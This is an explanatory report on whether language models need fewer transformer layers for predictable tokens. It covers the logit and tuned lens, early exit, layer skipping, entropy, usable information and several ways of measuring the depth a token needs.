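# Why predictable tokens need fewer layers in language models, and how low uncertainty relates to early exit

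## How a transformer predicts the next token

A language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece, or token, at a time. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, and a simple rule then picks one. After "Barack", nearly all of the probability falls on "Obama", but after "My neighbour's name is", it is spread over many names. A standard model runs the same number of layers, or successive stages of computation, in both cases. That number is part of the model's design, and *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) notes that it is the main factor in how much computation each token takes.

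This report examines the claim that a model needs fewer layers to predict the next token when the context nearly determines it than when many tokens are plausible, and so could produce predictable tokens with less computation. The narrow form of the claim covers names and set phrases that the model has stored in its weights, and the broad form covers every token the model is nearly certain about.

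### Tokens and hidden states

A tokenizer, a program that runs before the model, cuts the text into pieces called tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for much of this kind of work, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Most common English words have their own token, while rarer ones are split into several. *Tokka-Bench* (2026), a comparison of tokenizers, reports an average of 1.3 tokens per English word for OpenAI's gpt-oss models and 7.5 per Hindi word for GPT-2. Some words can be split in more than one way. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) gives the example of "table", which can be a single token or "ta" followed by "ble", in which case the model has to rebuild the word from its parts.

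A name can span several tokens even when each word in it is a single token. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "New York City", a three-token completion of "The Statue of Liberty is located in". The model makes a separate prediction for each token, and by the last two, the text already contains the beginning of the name.

The network that makes these predictions is nearly always a transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture for large language models. For each token position, it keeps a hidden state, a vector of fixed length (1,600 numbers in the largest GPT-2). This vector starts as the token's embedding, which the model looks up in a table; GPT-2 also adds a vector that encodes the position. Each layer then changes the hidden state at every position. The vector that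 starts as the embedding of "Barack" has to end as a prediction of the next token.

### What a layer adds

Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention moves information from one position to another. From the hidden state at each position it computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying with matrices that the model learned in training. To update position $t$, it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position up to and including $t$. Each product is a score for how relevant that position is, and attention converts the scores into weights that sum to one. It then adds up the value vectors in those proportions:

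$$o_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \alpha_{tj}\, v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is the value vector of position $j$, and $\alpha_{tj}$ is the weight that position $t$ gives it. Another matrix maps $o_t$ back to full length, and the layer adds the result to the hidden state at $t$. Several such units, called heads, run in parallel, each with its own matrices. Only attention heads move information between positions, so any influence of the word "neighbour" on what comes after "is" must pass through at least one of them.

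The feed-forward network works on each position separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get a much longer vector, typically four times as long (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). It then applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry; the original transformer replaced negative numbers with zero. Finally, it multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length and adds the result to the hidden state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their research survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that attention mostly routes and combines information across positions, while feed-forward networks often transform features and retrieve factual knowledge.

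In GPT-2, the feed-forward network reads the hidden state after attention has updated it. In Pythia, a family of openly available research models, attention and the feed-forward network read the same input and run in parallel. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) lists 12, 24, 36 and 48 layers for the four sizes of GPT-2. GPT-3 has 96 layers.

### From the last hidden state to a token

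After the last layer the model normalises the hidden state, which brings its entries to a standard scale, and multiplies it by the output matrix. This matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and each row yields one score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

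where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens. Logits of 5, 2 and 1 would give probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, which is roughly the situation after "Barack". Logits of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0 would give 36.7%, 33.2% and 30.1%, which is more like the neighbour's name.

A rule outside the network then picks the token. The two usual rules are greedy choice, which takes the token with the highest probability, and sampling, which draws one at random according to the probabilities (*Failure by Interference*, 2025). After "Barack", the two rules will nearly always agree. For the neighbour's name, greedy choice returns the same name every time, while sampling often returns a different one. The rule also affects how accurate an approximation has to be. If an approximation that uses less compute gets the top token right but the other probabilities wrong,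 the greedy choice stays the same, but sampling produces different results.

### One prediction, step by step

Take the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers, and the text "The former president Barack", and assume that each word is one token.

1. The tokenizer turns the text into four integers, each the index of a token in the vocabulary.
2. The model looks up four embeddings and adds the position vectors. It now has four hidden states.
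3. In layer 1, attention at the "Barack" position scores all four positions, mixes their value vectors and adds the mixture to the hidden state. The feed-forward network reads the updated hidden state and adds its own output. The other three positions go through the same operations in parallel, though each has access only to itself and to the positions before it.
4. Layers 2 to 12 repeat the procedure with their own weights.
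5. The model normalises the hidden state at the last position and multiplies it by the output matrix, which gives 50,257 logits. Softmax turns them into probabilities.
6. Greedy choice picks the most probable token, presumably "Obama", and the program appends it to the text.

The model follows the same steps for "My neighbour's name is" and does the same amount of work per token, except that attention needs a little more computation as the text gets longer.

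To predict the token after "Obama", the model does not have to process the first four tokens again. Their hidden states do not change, because they have no access to later positions. The new position needs their keys and values but, as *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) points out, not their queries, since only the current query enters the sum for $o_t$. Implementations therefore store the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache and reuse them, which saves computation but takes up memory. The cache holds separate entries for every layer, so the smallest GPT-2 stores twelve sets of keys and values for each token. *InfoFlow KV* (2026) divides generation into prefilling, in which the model fills the cache for the entire prompt in a single pass, and decoding, in which it generates one token at a time and adds that token's entries to the cache.

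### Reading a prediction before the last layer

Since both parts of a layer only ever add to the hidden state, the result after any layer is a running sum. Write $h_0$ for the embedding at some position, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ for what attention and the feed-forward network add there in layer $k$. After layer $\ell$ the hidden state is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

The first term in the sum is the embedding itself, which passes directly to the output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that a model with no layers, which has only this term, could at best predict each token from the one before it, based on how often the two occur together. Their example of a pair that this direct path helps to represent is "Barack" and "Obama".

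Every partial sum has the same length as the final one, so nothing prevents anyone from multiplying it by the output matrix. In 2020 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist did this with GPT-2, in a post titled *interpreting GPT*, and called the method the logit lens:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

In this formula, $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$ at the position being studied, and norm is the normalisation that the model normally applies only after its last layer. $W$ is the model's own output matrix, and softmax is the function given above. The result $p_\ell$ holds one probability for each token in the vocabulary. At the last layer it is the model's output, and at an earlier layer it is the output the model would have given if the remaining layers had added nothing.

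In one of the post's examples, GPT-2's latest input token is "aut", the start of "autoregressive". At an intermediate layer, the top candidate for the next token is "oreceptor", which would make "autoreceptor". At a later layer, it is the correct "oregressive".

The arithmetic does not guarantee that intermediate states decode into anything sensible. As nostalgebraist notes, a model could perform the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors at every layer. It would lose no information, but the lens would show nonsense. nostalgebraist suggests two reasons why real models may avoid this. A layer that adds to its input can easily leave that input unchanged, so the vectors tend to keep the same coordinates unless there is some reason to switch. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

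Still, layers do drift apart in how they represent things, and for some models the plain lens works badly. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, add a correction for each layer:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W \cdot \mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

The square matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ translate the hidden state of layer $\ell$ into a form that the output matrix can decode. Training starts with a translation that leaves the hidden state unchanged, then adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the decoded distribution and the model's final one. The model itself stays fixed. Training doesn't use the true next token, so the lens isn't rewarded for learning things the model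 has not. With hidden states of 1,600 numbers, each $A_\ell$ has 2.56 million entries, while a separate output matrix for every layer would need about 80 million entries per layer.

Both lenses have biases, and Barez and colleagues stress that later layers might not use the information a lens decodes from a hidden state.

### Early exit and layer skipping

A lens saves no computation because the model still runs all its layers. With early exit, the model stops at an intermediate layer and outputs the token decoded there. In the procedure described in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (2022), the system computes a confidence score between 0 and 1 after each layer. If the score reaches a threshold, the system outputs that layer's top token; otherwise it runs the next layer. A token whose score never reaches the threshold goes through the full stack. Researchers call tokens whose scores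 stabilise early "easy tokens", and Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* that the overall benefit depends on how many of them a text contains.

With layer skipping, the skipped layers don't have to be the last ones. A token can bypass layer 9 and still run layer 10. *AVERT* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which most layers have a small network called a router. The router takes the token's current hidden state and a computing budget for the whole request, and determines whether the layer runs. If the layer is skipped, the hidden state passes on with only a light learned correction. Two tokens in the same answer can therefore use different amounts of computation. In a 32-layer model, one might run 12 layers and the other 20, which meets a budget of 50% on average.

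Both methods leave gaps in the KV cache. A token that exits after layer 5 of 12 writes no keys or values at layers 6 to 12, although later tokens that run those layers would normally attend to them. In AVERT, a skipped layer also writes no entry, so later tokens attend to a shorter history at that layer. Early-exit systems have to substitute something for the missing entries, which adds computation or reduces accuracy.

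## What makes a token predictable

Early-exit systems usually use the model's confidence to decide whether a token can skip the remaining layers. Confidence is a property of the probability distribution over next tokens, and it can be high for reasons that have little to do with how much computation the prediction needs. Two formulas from information theory measure confidence.

### Surprisal and entropy

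The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability in context. If the model gives token $x$ the probability $p(x)$ after the text so far, then

$$s(x) = -\log_2 p(x)$$

With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with probability 1/1,024 has 10 bits, and a certain token has none. Entropy is the average surprisal over everything that could come next, which is why Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages*, also call it expected surprisal:

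$$H = \sum_x p(x)\,s(x) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

For GPT-2, with its 50,257 tokens, it lies between 0 and about 15.6 bits.

Suppose a model gives "Obama" a probability of 0.97 after "Barack", and 30 other tokens share the remaining 0.03 equally. "Obama" then has a surprisal of 0.044 bits and each of the others 9.97 bits, so

$$H = 0.97 \times 0.044 + 30 \times 0.001 \times 9.97 \approx 0.34 \text{ bits}$$

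If the model instead assigns a probability of 1/32 to each of 32 names after "My neighbour's name is", each name has a surprisal of 5 bits, and the entropy is also 5 bits.

Most of the 0.34 bits comes from the thirty unlikely tokens. Entropy depends on how the remaining 0.03 of probability is spread, as well as on the top probability. If one other token held all of the 0.03, the entropy would be 0.19 bits, and if all 50,256 other tokens shared it equally, the entropy would be 0.66 bits. Greedy decoding would pick "Obama" in all three cases. An exit rule with a threshold on the top probability would also treat them alike, but one with a threshold on entropy might not.

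The layer at which entropy is measured also matters. Final entropy is the entropy of the distribution after the last layer. Intermediate entropy is the entropy of a distribution decoded from an earlier layer. An exit rule can use only the second of the two.

Low final entropy is common, at least in some kinds of text. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) computed it for more than a million tokens that Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B wrote while solving problems from a mathematics competition. Just over half had an entropy below 0.01, which is close to certainty in bits or nats, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672. Low-entropy tokens tended to be word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas, while high-entropy tokens tended to be words like "however" and "suppose", where the reasoning can branch. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports the same lopsided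 pattern in two collections of mathematical reasoning. Ordinary prose may well have a smaller share of near-certain tokens.

### Uncertainty in the text and in the model

A spread-out distribution can mean that the text could continue in many ways or that the model lacks a fact. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin et al., 2024) gives an example of each. "Vänern is" has many natural continuations, and no amount of training would change that. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has hardly any besides "Sweden" (although "the European Union" would also be true), so a spread-out distribution there means the model is missing knowledge. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic.

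Write $q$ for the true distribution of next tokens in a given context and $p$ for the model's. The model's average surprisal at the real text splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_x q(x)\log_2 p(x) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

$H(q)$ is the uncertainty of the text itself, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the extra loss from the model's distribution $p$ differing from $q$. The model's own entropy, $H(p)$, differs from both and can be very low even when the model is wrong. For example, a model might put 0.99 on "Finland" after "Vänern is the largest lake in", although Vänern is in Sweden.

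Predictive entropy does not distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty (*Kernel Token Contradiction*, 2026), so Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. Where a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model was unsure and a 30-billion-parameter one was nearly certain, the token tended to be a date, a person or a technical term. The larger model is an imperfect stand-in because it has gaps of its own. But simple classifiers given the small model's hidden states could predict quite accurately when a larger model would be confident, even though the training tokens came from narrow bands of small-model entropy. Hidden states therefore carry information about uncertainty that entropy does not capture.

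For most questions about layers, the relevant entropy is the model's own. "Obama" is predictable for GPT-2, but it would not be for the same network trained only on text from 1990.

### Predictability and frequency

How predictable a token is depends on its context as well as its frequency. If "the" made up 5% of all tokens, a model that used only token frequencies would give it a surprisal of 4.3 bits everywhere. A model that also used context might give it a surprisal close to zero after "in the middle of" and above ten bits after "My neighbour's name is". "Molehill" is rare, but it is almost certain after "make a mountain out of a".

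Psychologists who study reading have long had to separate a word's frequency from its predictability. Surprisal theory holds that people take longer to read less predictable words, much as language models are claimed to need more layers for less predictable tokens. Goodkind and Bicknell (2021), in *Local word statistics affect reading times independently of surprisal*, found that a word's probability given only the one or two words before it affects reading time even when surprisal is equal, as earlier work had shown for word frequency. *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026), a study of Spanish readers, reports separate effects of similar size: readers looked longer at words with higher surprisal and more briefly at frequent words. These findings aren't evidence about transformers, but they do mean that researchers studying layers can mistake an effect of frequency for one of predictability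 unless they control for both.

### Why a token can be nearly determined

Sometimes a token is predictable because the model has memorized the sequence it belongs to. "Obama" after "Barack" completes a name, "ear" after "play it by" completes an idiom, and "way" after "by the" completes a collocation, a group of words that occur together far more often than they would by chance. Little else in the context points to the right token in these cases.

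In other cases, the next token is already in the prompt. If a story introduces a Dr Adeyemi-Holt and later mentions "Dr Adeyemi", the model can copy the rest of the name even if it never appeared in the training data. Copying is also common in places where it is easy to overlook, such as the final answers in GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with written solutions. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *When the next byte's type is fixed*, found that the final answer repeats the last number before it in 94.6% of the test solutions, although it looks like the result of a calculation.

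Grammar and spelling also narrow the choice. An open quotation needs a closing mark, and "neither" leads to "nor". But they often determine only the type of token. After a dollar sign in a worked solution, the next token is likely to be a digit, but ten equally likely digits still leave $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits of uncertainty.

Finally, a token may be predictable because a calculation has only one right answer. For example, "17 × 23 =" is followed by "391", which a model cannot infer from grammar or copy from the prompt. Finding the next number in a numbered list is a much simpler calculation of the same kind.

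The categories overlap. A model could complete "it's raining cats and" from the stored idiom or because cats and dogs go together. "Boys will be boys" is an idiom, but its last word also copies its first. "7 × 8 = 56" occurs so often in print that a model may well have stored it like a phrase.

### What counts as memorised

A memorised continuation is a next token that the model can supply from a sequence stored in its weights. A correct prediction might also come from general knowledge of the language, so *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (Haviv, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) sets two conditions on the prompt. It must have a single correct continuation whatever the surrounding context, and changing or removing part of it must make other continuations possible. A model that completes such a prompt correctly has very probably recalled the phrase. For example, general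 knowledge would allow "wine", "water" or "juice" after "crying over spilt", so a model that predicts "milk" has very probably recalled the idiom.

Haviv and colleagues gathered English idioms and discarded 55.7% of them, mostly for having fewer than four words ("break a" can continue with "window" or "promise" as well as "leg"). Of the 814 that remained, GPT-2 medium completed 364 and GPT-2 large completed 392. A phrase can thus be fixed in the language without a particular model having memorised it. *Memorization or Reasoning?* (2025) tested newer models such as GPT-4o and found that they generally memorise more idioms in English, German and Chinese than in Korean, Arabic and Turkish. Names meet the two conditions only loosely. "Barack" can also come before "and Michelle", so even a perfect model would not put all its probability on "Obama".

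Much of the research on memorisation concerns longer passages. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) counts a passage as memorised if a model, given 32 tokens of its training text, generates the next 32 exactly. This test needs 64 tokens of text, so it can't be applied to an idiom of four or five words. It also counts passages such as "Go Go Go" or a run of ascending numbers, which a model can continue by applying the pattern even if the exact text never appeared in training. The paper confirms that passages with low average surprisal are far more likely to be memorised, but low surprisal alone does not prove that a model has stored a passage, because the passage may just follow a simple pattern.

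*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that models may rebuild memorised passages from features they learned for language in general, so a "stored" phrase need not be held in a separate part of the model. A continuation counts as memorised if the model could not reliably have produced the token without training on the phrase, regardless of how it retrieves the phrase.

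### Entropy and computation in four cases

Let "computation" mean the work it takes to get from the prompt to a good distribution over next tokens, given what the model has already stored. Crossing this with entropy gives four cases:

| | Little computation | Much computation |
|---|---|---|
| **Low entropy** | "Barack" → "Obama" | "17 × 23 =" → "391" |
| **High entropy** | "My neighbour's name is" → an arbitrary first name | "A good move here is" → one of several chess moves, each of which needs analysis |

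Predicting "Obama" takes a lookup. To predict "391" as the product of 17 and 23, a model can work out 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 3 = 51 and then add them, so the answer remains open until the last step. A model that had memorized this product could look it up instead. Memorization works for small numbers, but there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers to memorize.

The neighbour's name has high entropy, but its distribution is easy to produce. The model needs little more than a stored list of names with their frequencies, and more computation will not reveal the name. The chess position requires analysis. If there are 30 legal moves and the model has done no analysis, it can do no better than spread its probability evenly over all of them, which gives 4.9 bits of entropy. If a long analysis shows that four moves are equally good and the rest lose, the right distribution has 2 bits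 of entropy. The model needs the analysis to find that distribution, even though four moves remain equally likely.

Since all four cells have members, a token's entropy does not by itself determine how much computation the token needs. Any link between the two in a real model is an empirical matter that depends on what the model has stored and how often each case occurs in the text. If 95% of the near-certain tokens in some text were names, word endings and copies, and 5% were results of calculations, low entropy would usually indicate an easy token. An exit rule that relied on it could still fail on the calculations, where a wrong token does the most damage.

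### Logical depth

The physicist Charles Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, drew a similar distinction for strings of digits. He imagines a universal computer that runs random programs. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that it outputs the string $x$ and halts, and $P_t(x)$ the probability that it does so within $t$ steps. The string is $t$-deep with $b$ bits of confidence if

$$\frac{P_t(x)}{P(x)} < 2^{-b}$$

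A random program is more likely to match a given short program than a given long one, so short programs contribute most to these probabilities. Roughly, a string is deep if every program that produces it quickly contains a lot of unnecessary detail.

A million zeros are shallow, because a short loop prints them quickly. A million coin tosses contain the maximum amount of information, but they are also shallow, because the best program just contains the string and prints it. The second million digits of π have a short description, but the known short programs for them are slow, so the string may be deep, though nobody has proved it. In a later post, *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), Bennett adds that padding a string with random digits hardly changes its depth. So if the digits of π are deep, the same digits followed by a million coin tosses are deep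 and full of information. These four strings correspond to the four cells of the table.

The definition does not carry over directly to a single token. Sixteen bits are enough to specify any token in GPT-2's vocabulary, so a program that just prints the token, such as "391", is never much longer than the shortest program that produces it. Printing is fast, so no token can be deep with high confidence. Bennett's post also defines depth relative to an input, where $y$ is deep relative to $x$ if all nearly shortest programs for computing $y$ from $x$ are slow. This is closer to predicting a token from a prompt. But multiplication is fast on Bennett's scale, and it may not be fast for a model with 12 layers. Capturing that difference requires a definition that can limit computation as tightly as a fixed number of layers does.

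### Information for a bounded predictor

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide one. They start with a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that an observer is able to use. The entropy of $Y$ given $X$ for this observer is the lowest average surprisal that any member of the family can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big]$$

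Here $f[x](y)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ assigns to outcome $y$ after receiving $x$. Usable information is how much access to $X$ lowers this entropy, $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$. If the family contains every possible predictor, both quantities reduce to their standard Shannon versions. Enlarging the family never raises the entropy. For example, an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt an encrypted message and recover all the information in the original, while a realistic observer can use almost none of it.

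The same is true of multiplication. Suppose a prompt asks for the product of two whole numbers, and the answer always has three digits. With unlimited computation, the entropy of the answer is zero. A predictor that can only work out that the answer has three digits can reduce the entropy to $\log_2 900 \approx 9.8$ bits, or somewhat less if some answers are more common than others. If it can also multiply the last digits of the two numbers, which gives the last digit of the answer, 90 candidates remain and the entropy is at most 6.5 bits.

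Let $\mathcal{V}_\ell$ contain all the predictors that can be built from $\ell$ transformer layers of a given width. An extra layer can always add zero to the hidden state, so $H_{\mathcal{V}_\ell}$ never rises as $\ell$ grows. For names like "Barack" it should be near zero after very few layers. For products it would reach zero later, and for the neighbour's name it would stay high at any depth. In the chess example it would fall slowly and stop above zero. Final entropy corresponds to the level at which the curve flattens out, and the computation a token needs corresponds to the layer at which this happens. Tokens with the same final entropy can therefore need different numbers of layers, as names and products would.

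A trained model may not follow this curve, because training normally optimizes only the final prediction, not the best possible prediction at each layer. The definition of usable information also averages over many prompts. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a pointwise version for a single input and outcome, which can be negative if the model would have predicted the outcome better without the input.

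A string can be much less predictable to an observer with limited computation than to one without limits. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) show this in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* using pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can tell from true randomness. If the seed has $k$ bits and the output has $n$, the standard entropy of the output is only $k$ bits. They prove that its entropy for an observer limited to polynomial time is nearly $n$ bits, assuming that such generators exist, as most cryptographers believe. They also suggest that weaker limits, such as a fixed circuit depth, may matter for machine learning.

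Vera Zúñiga's experiments show that a system that allocates computation by a weak predictor's entropy can allocate too little to results that need calculation. The *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) processes text as bytes, the units in which computers store characters. A small model estimates the entropy of each next byte, and when the estimate is high, the system starts a new group of bytes and runs the large model once. In worked solutions, the small model cannot calculate the number after an equals sign, but it can predict that the next byte is a digit, which keeps its entropy at or below roughly 3.32 bits. When the budget let the large model run at only 10% of bytes, the entropy threshold for starting a new group was also about 3.32 bits. Vera Zúñiga found that the system then started a new group at 16% of computed results and got 19% of the results right, even with the correct text before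 each one.

Vera Zúñiga replaced the equals sign with "is", which a word could follow as easily as a number. The share of these values that started a new group rose from 18.9% to 65.7%, though the arithmetic was the same. However, the change also adds a byte before each value. The problem eases with larger budgets; by default, the system starts a new group at about a quarter of the bytes in such solutions.

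## How the depth a token needs is measured

The usable-information curve describes the best prediction that any network of $\ell$ layers could make, but nobody can compute it for networks of realistic size. Researchers instead follow a single token through the layers of one trained model and look for the layer at which the prediction seems ready. They have several ways of choosing that layer, and these can give very different results for the same token.

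### Prediction depth

These measures come partly from computer vision. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) measured how many layers an image classifier uses before its answer is effectively fixed. After each layer, they found the 30 training images whose hidden states were closest to a given image's, and had those neighbours vote on its label. The prediction depth is the earliest layer at which the vote matches the network's final answer and keeps matching it at every later layer. If the vote based on the raw image and all later votes match that answer, the depth is 0.

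Images with a high prediction depth tended to look confusing or mislabelled. Average depth was lowest for Fashion MNIST, a set of simple clothing pictures, and highest for CIFAR100, which has 100 classes of photographs.

Belrose and colleagues applied prediction depth to language models, using the tuned lens instead of nearest neighbours. They tested it on Pythia 12B by comparing prediction depth with the point in training at which the model's answer to a question stopped changing. Questions that the model learned later tended to have a greater depth, and the correlation was positive on all eleven tasks, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66. The measured depth depends on the lens as well as the model. With the logit lens, the correlation was lower on eight of the eleven tasks, and on a task about duplicate questions it was −0.34 instead of 0.59.

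### Measures that use a lens

Write $p_\ell$ for the distribution decoded after layer $\ell$, $L$ for the number of layers, and $y$ for the top token after the last one. The first rank-1 layer is the earliest layer at which $y$ is the top candidate:

$$d_{\text{first}} = \min\{\ell : \arg\max p_\ell = y\}$$

Gupta and colleagues use this measure because they want to find the minimum computation needed for a token to reach the top rank. It doesn't track whether the token stays there in later layers.

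The saturation layer is the layer after which the top candidate no longer changes:

$$d_{\text{sat}} = \min\{\ell : \arg\max p_k = y \text{ for all } k \ge \ell\}$$

The last crossing is the same measure as prediction depth. It can never be smaller than $d_{\text{first}}$, and it is known only after all the layers have run, since any later layer could still change the top candidate. Gupta and colleagues repeated their analysis with the last crossing instead of the first and found similar patterns, so on average the choice did not matter much for their questions, though it can matter a great deal for a single token.

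Both measures ignore everything below first place. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, compare whole distributions instead, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p_L, p_\ell) = H\!\left(\frac{p_L + p_\ell}{2}\right) - \frac{1}{2}H(p_L) - \frac{1}{2}H(p_\ell)$$

$H$ is entropy, and the first term is the entropy of the average of the two distributions. The divergence is 0 if they are identical and 1 bit if they have no token in common. The settling depth is the first layer at which it drops to a threshold $g$ or below:

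$$d_{\text{settle}} = \min\{\ell : \mathrm{JSD}(p_L, p_\ell) \le g\}$$

Chen and colleagues set $g = 0.5$. They don't state the unit, but they also tried 0.75, which only makes sense in bits, because in nats the divergence never exceeds 0.69. Their formula takes the smallest divergence up to each layer, to enforce what they call a strict notion of settling. This doesn't change the measured depth, because the running minimum and the divergence itself first pass the threshold at the same layer. A token still counts as settled even if its distribution later moves away again.

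The threshold is also fairly lenient. If the final distribution puts all its probability on one token, the divergence falls below 0.5 once an earlier layer gives that token about 29%. A token can therefore count as settled while a single wrong candidate still holds the other 71%.

Chen and colleagues measure the share of tokens in an answer that settle late, at layer 31 or later in a 36-layer model, and relate it to whether the answer is correct. The correlation with accuracy depended heavily on the choice of distance. On problems from one mathematics competition, it was 0.87 with the Jensen–Shannon divergence and −0.70 with the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

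### Executed depth

In a model that can skip layers, one can simply count the layers that a token runs through. If $z_\ell$ is 1 when the token runs layer $\ell$ and 0 when it skips it, the executed depth is

$$d_{\text{exec}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} z_\ell$$

Zheng and colleagues describe a response from a 32-layer model with a budget of 60%. Its 125 routed tokens used between 2 and 31 layers each, and 19.6 on average. The minimum was 2 because the first two layers always run.

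Executed depth can be measured without a lens, and it counts computation that actually ran. But it reflects what a router learned to do under a budget, which may differ from what the token requires. In a fixed text, a router sometimes runs a layer for a token at a lower budget but skips that layer for the same token at a higher one. A router may also run a layer just to fill the KV cache for later tokens, since the training loss on those tokens can influence earlier routing decisions. There is some evidence that routers skip layers that matter less. When Zheng and colleagues compared running a layer with skipping it, the rank of the generated token changed less where the router had skipped the layer.

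### An eight-layer example

The measures can give completely different results for the same token. In a made-up example, a model with eight layers is given the prompt "She drank her tea from a". Its final layer assigns nearly equal probabilities to "cup" and "mug", and almost none to any other token.

| Layer | Top candidate | "cup" | "mug" | All others | JSD to final (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
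| 1 | "new" | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| 2 | "cup" | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 3 | "mug" | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 4 | "mug" | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 5 | "mug" | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 6 | "mug" | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 7 | "mug" | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.0003 |
| 8 | "cup" | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0 |

The first rank-1 layer is 2, where "cup" leads with only 15% of the probability because the rest is spread over many tokens. The settling depth is 4, though it would be 2 with a threshold of 0.75. The saturation layer is 8, since "cup" does not overtake "mug" until the last step. If a version of this model with routers skipped layers 4 and 7, its executed depth would be 6.

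The effect of stopping early depends on how the token is chosen. With greedy choice, stopping at layer 2 gives "cup", the same as the full model, while stopping anywhere from layer 3 to layer 7 gives "mug". With sampling, the effect is measured by the total variation distance between the early layer's distribution and the full model's, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. This distance is the smallest share of draws that would have to come out differently, and it is 0.80 at layer 2, 0.40 at layer 4 and 0.02 at layer 7. Layer 2 is therefore a safe place to stop under greedy choice but a terrible one under sampling, and the reverse is true of layer 7. Layer 4, where the token counts as settled, is a poor place to stop under both.

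### Decodable, finished and safe to stop

"This token needs $k$ layers" can mean that the answer can be decoded at layer $k$, that the model has finished processing the token at layer $k$, or that stopping at layer $k$ doesn't make the output worse. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

The first rank-1 layer shows only that the answer can be decoded there, and the lens may pick up information that the model doesn't use. Belrose and colleagues tested for this by replacing the hidden state's component along a direction with its average. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions that mattered more to the tuned lens also tended to matter more to the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89. So the lens mostly relies on features that the model also relies on. But this result is an average over many tokens, so it doesn't show whether the model uses a particular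 early guess.

A model has finished with an answer only if the later layers leave it unchanged, and saturation shows that they did so in one run. In *Looking Beyond the Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that the hidden state carries a signal that the top prediction is settled. They looked for pairs of positions in a text where GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2, predicted the same token but saturated at very different layers, such as 25 and 40. They then copied the hidden state from the position that saturated at the earlier layer into the next layer at the other position. That position usually saturated at the layer where they inserted the state if the state came from the saturation layer or later, but almost never if it came from before the saturation layer.

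The experiment does intervene on the model, but part of the result follows from the set-up. The state just before saturation decodes to a different token by definition, so inserting it could hardly produce immediate saturation. A state from after saturation already decodes to the shared token, and that token's lead may be large enough to survive the remaining layers without any separate signal.

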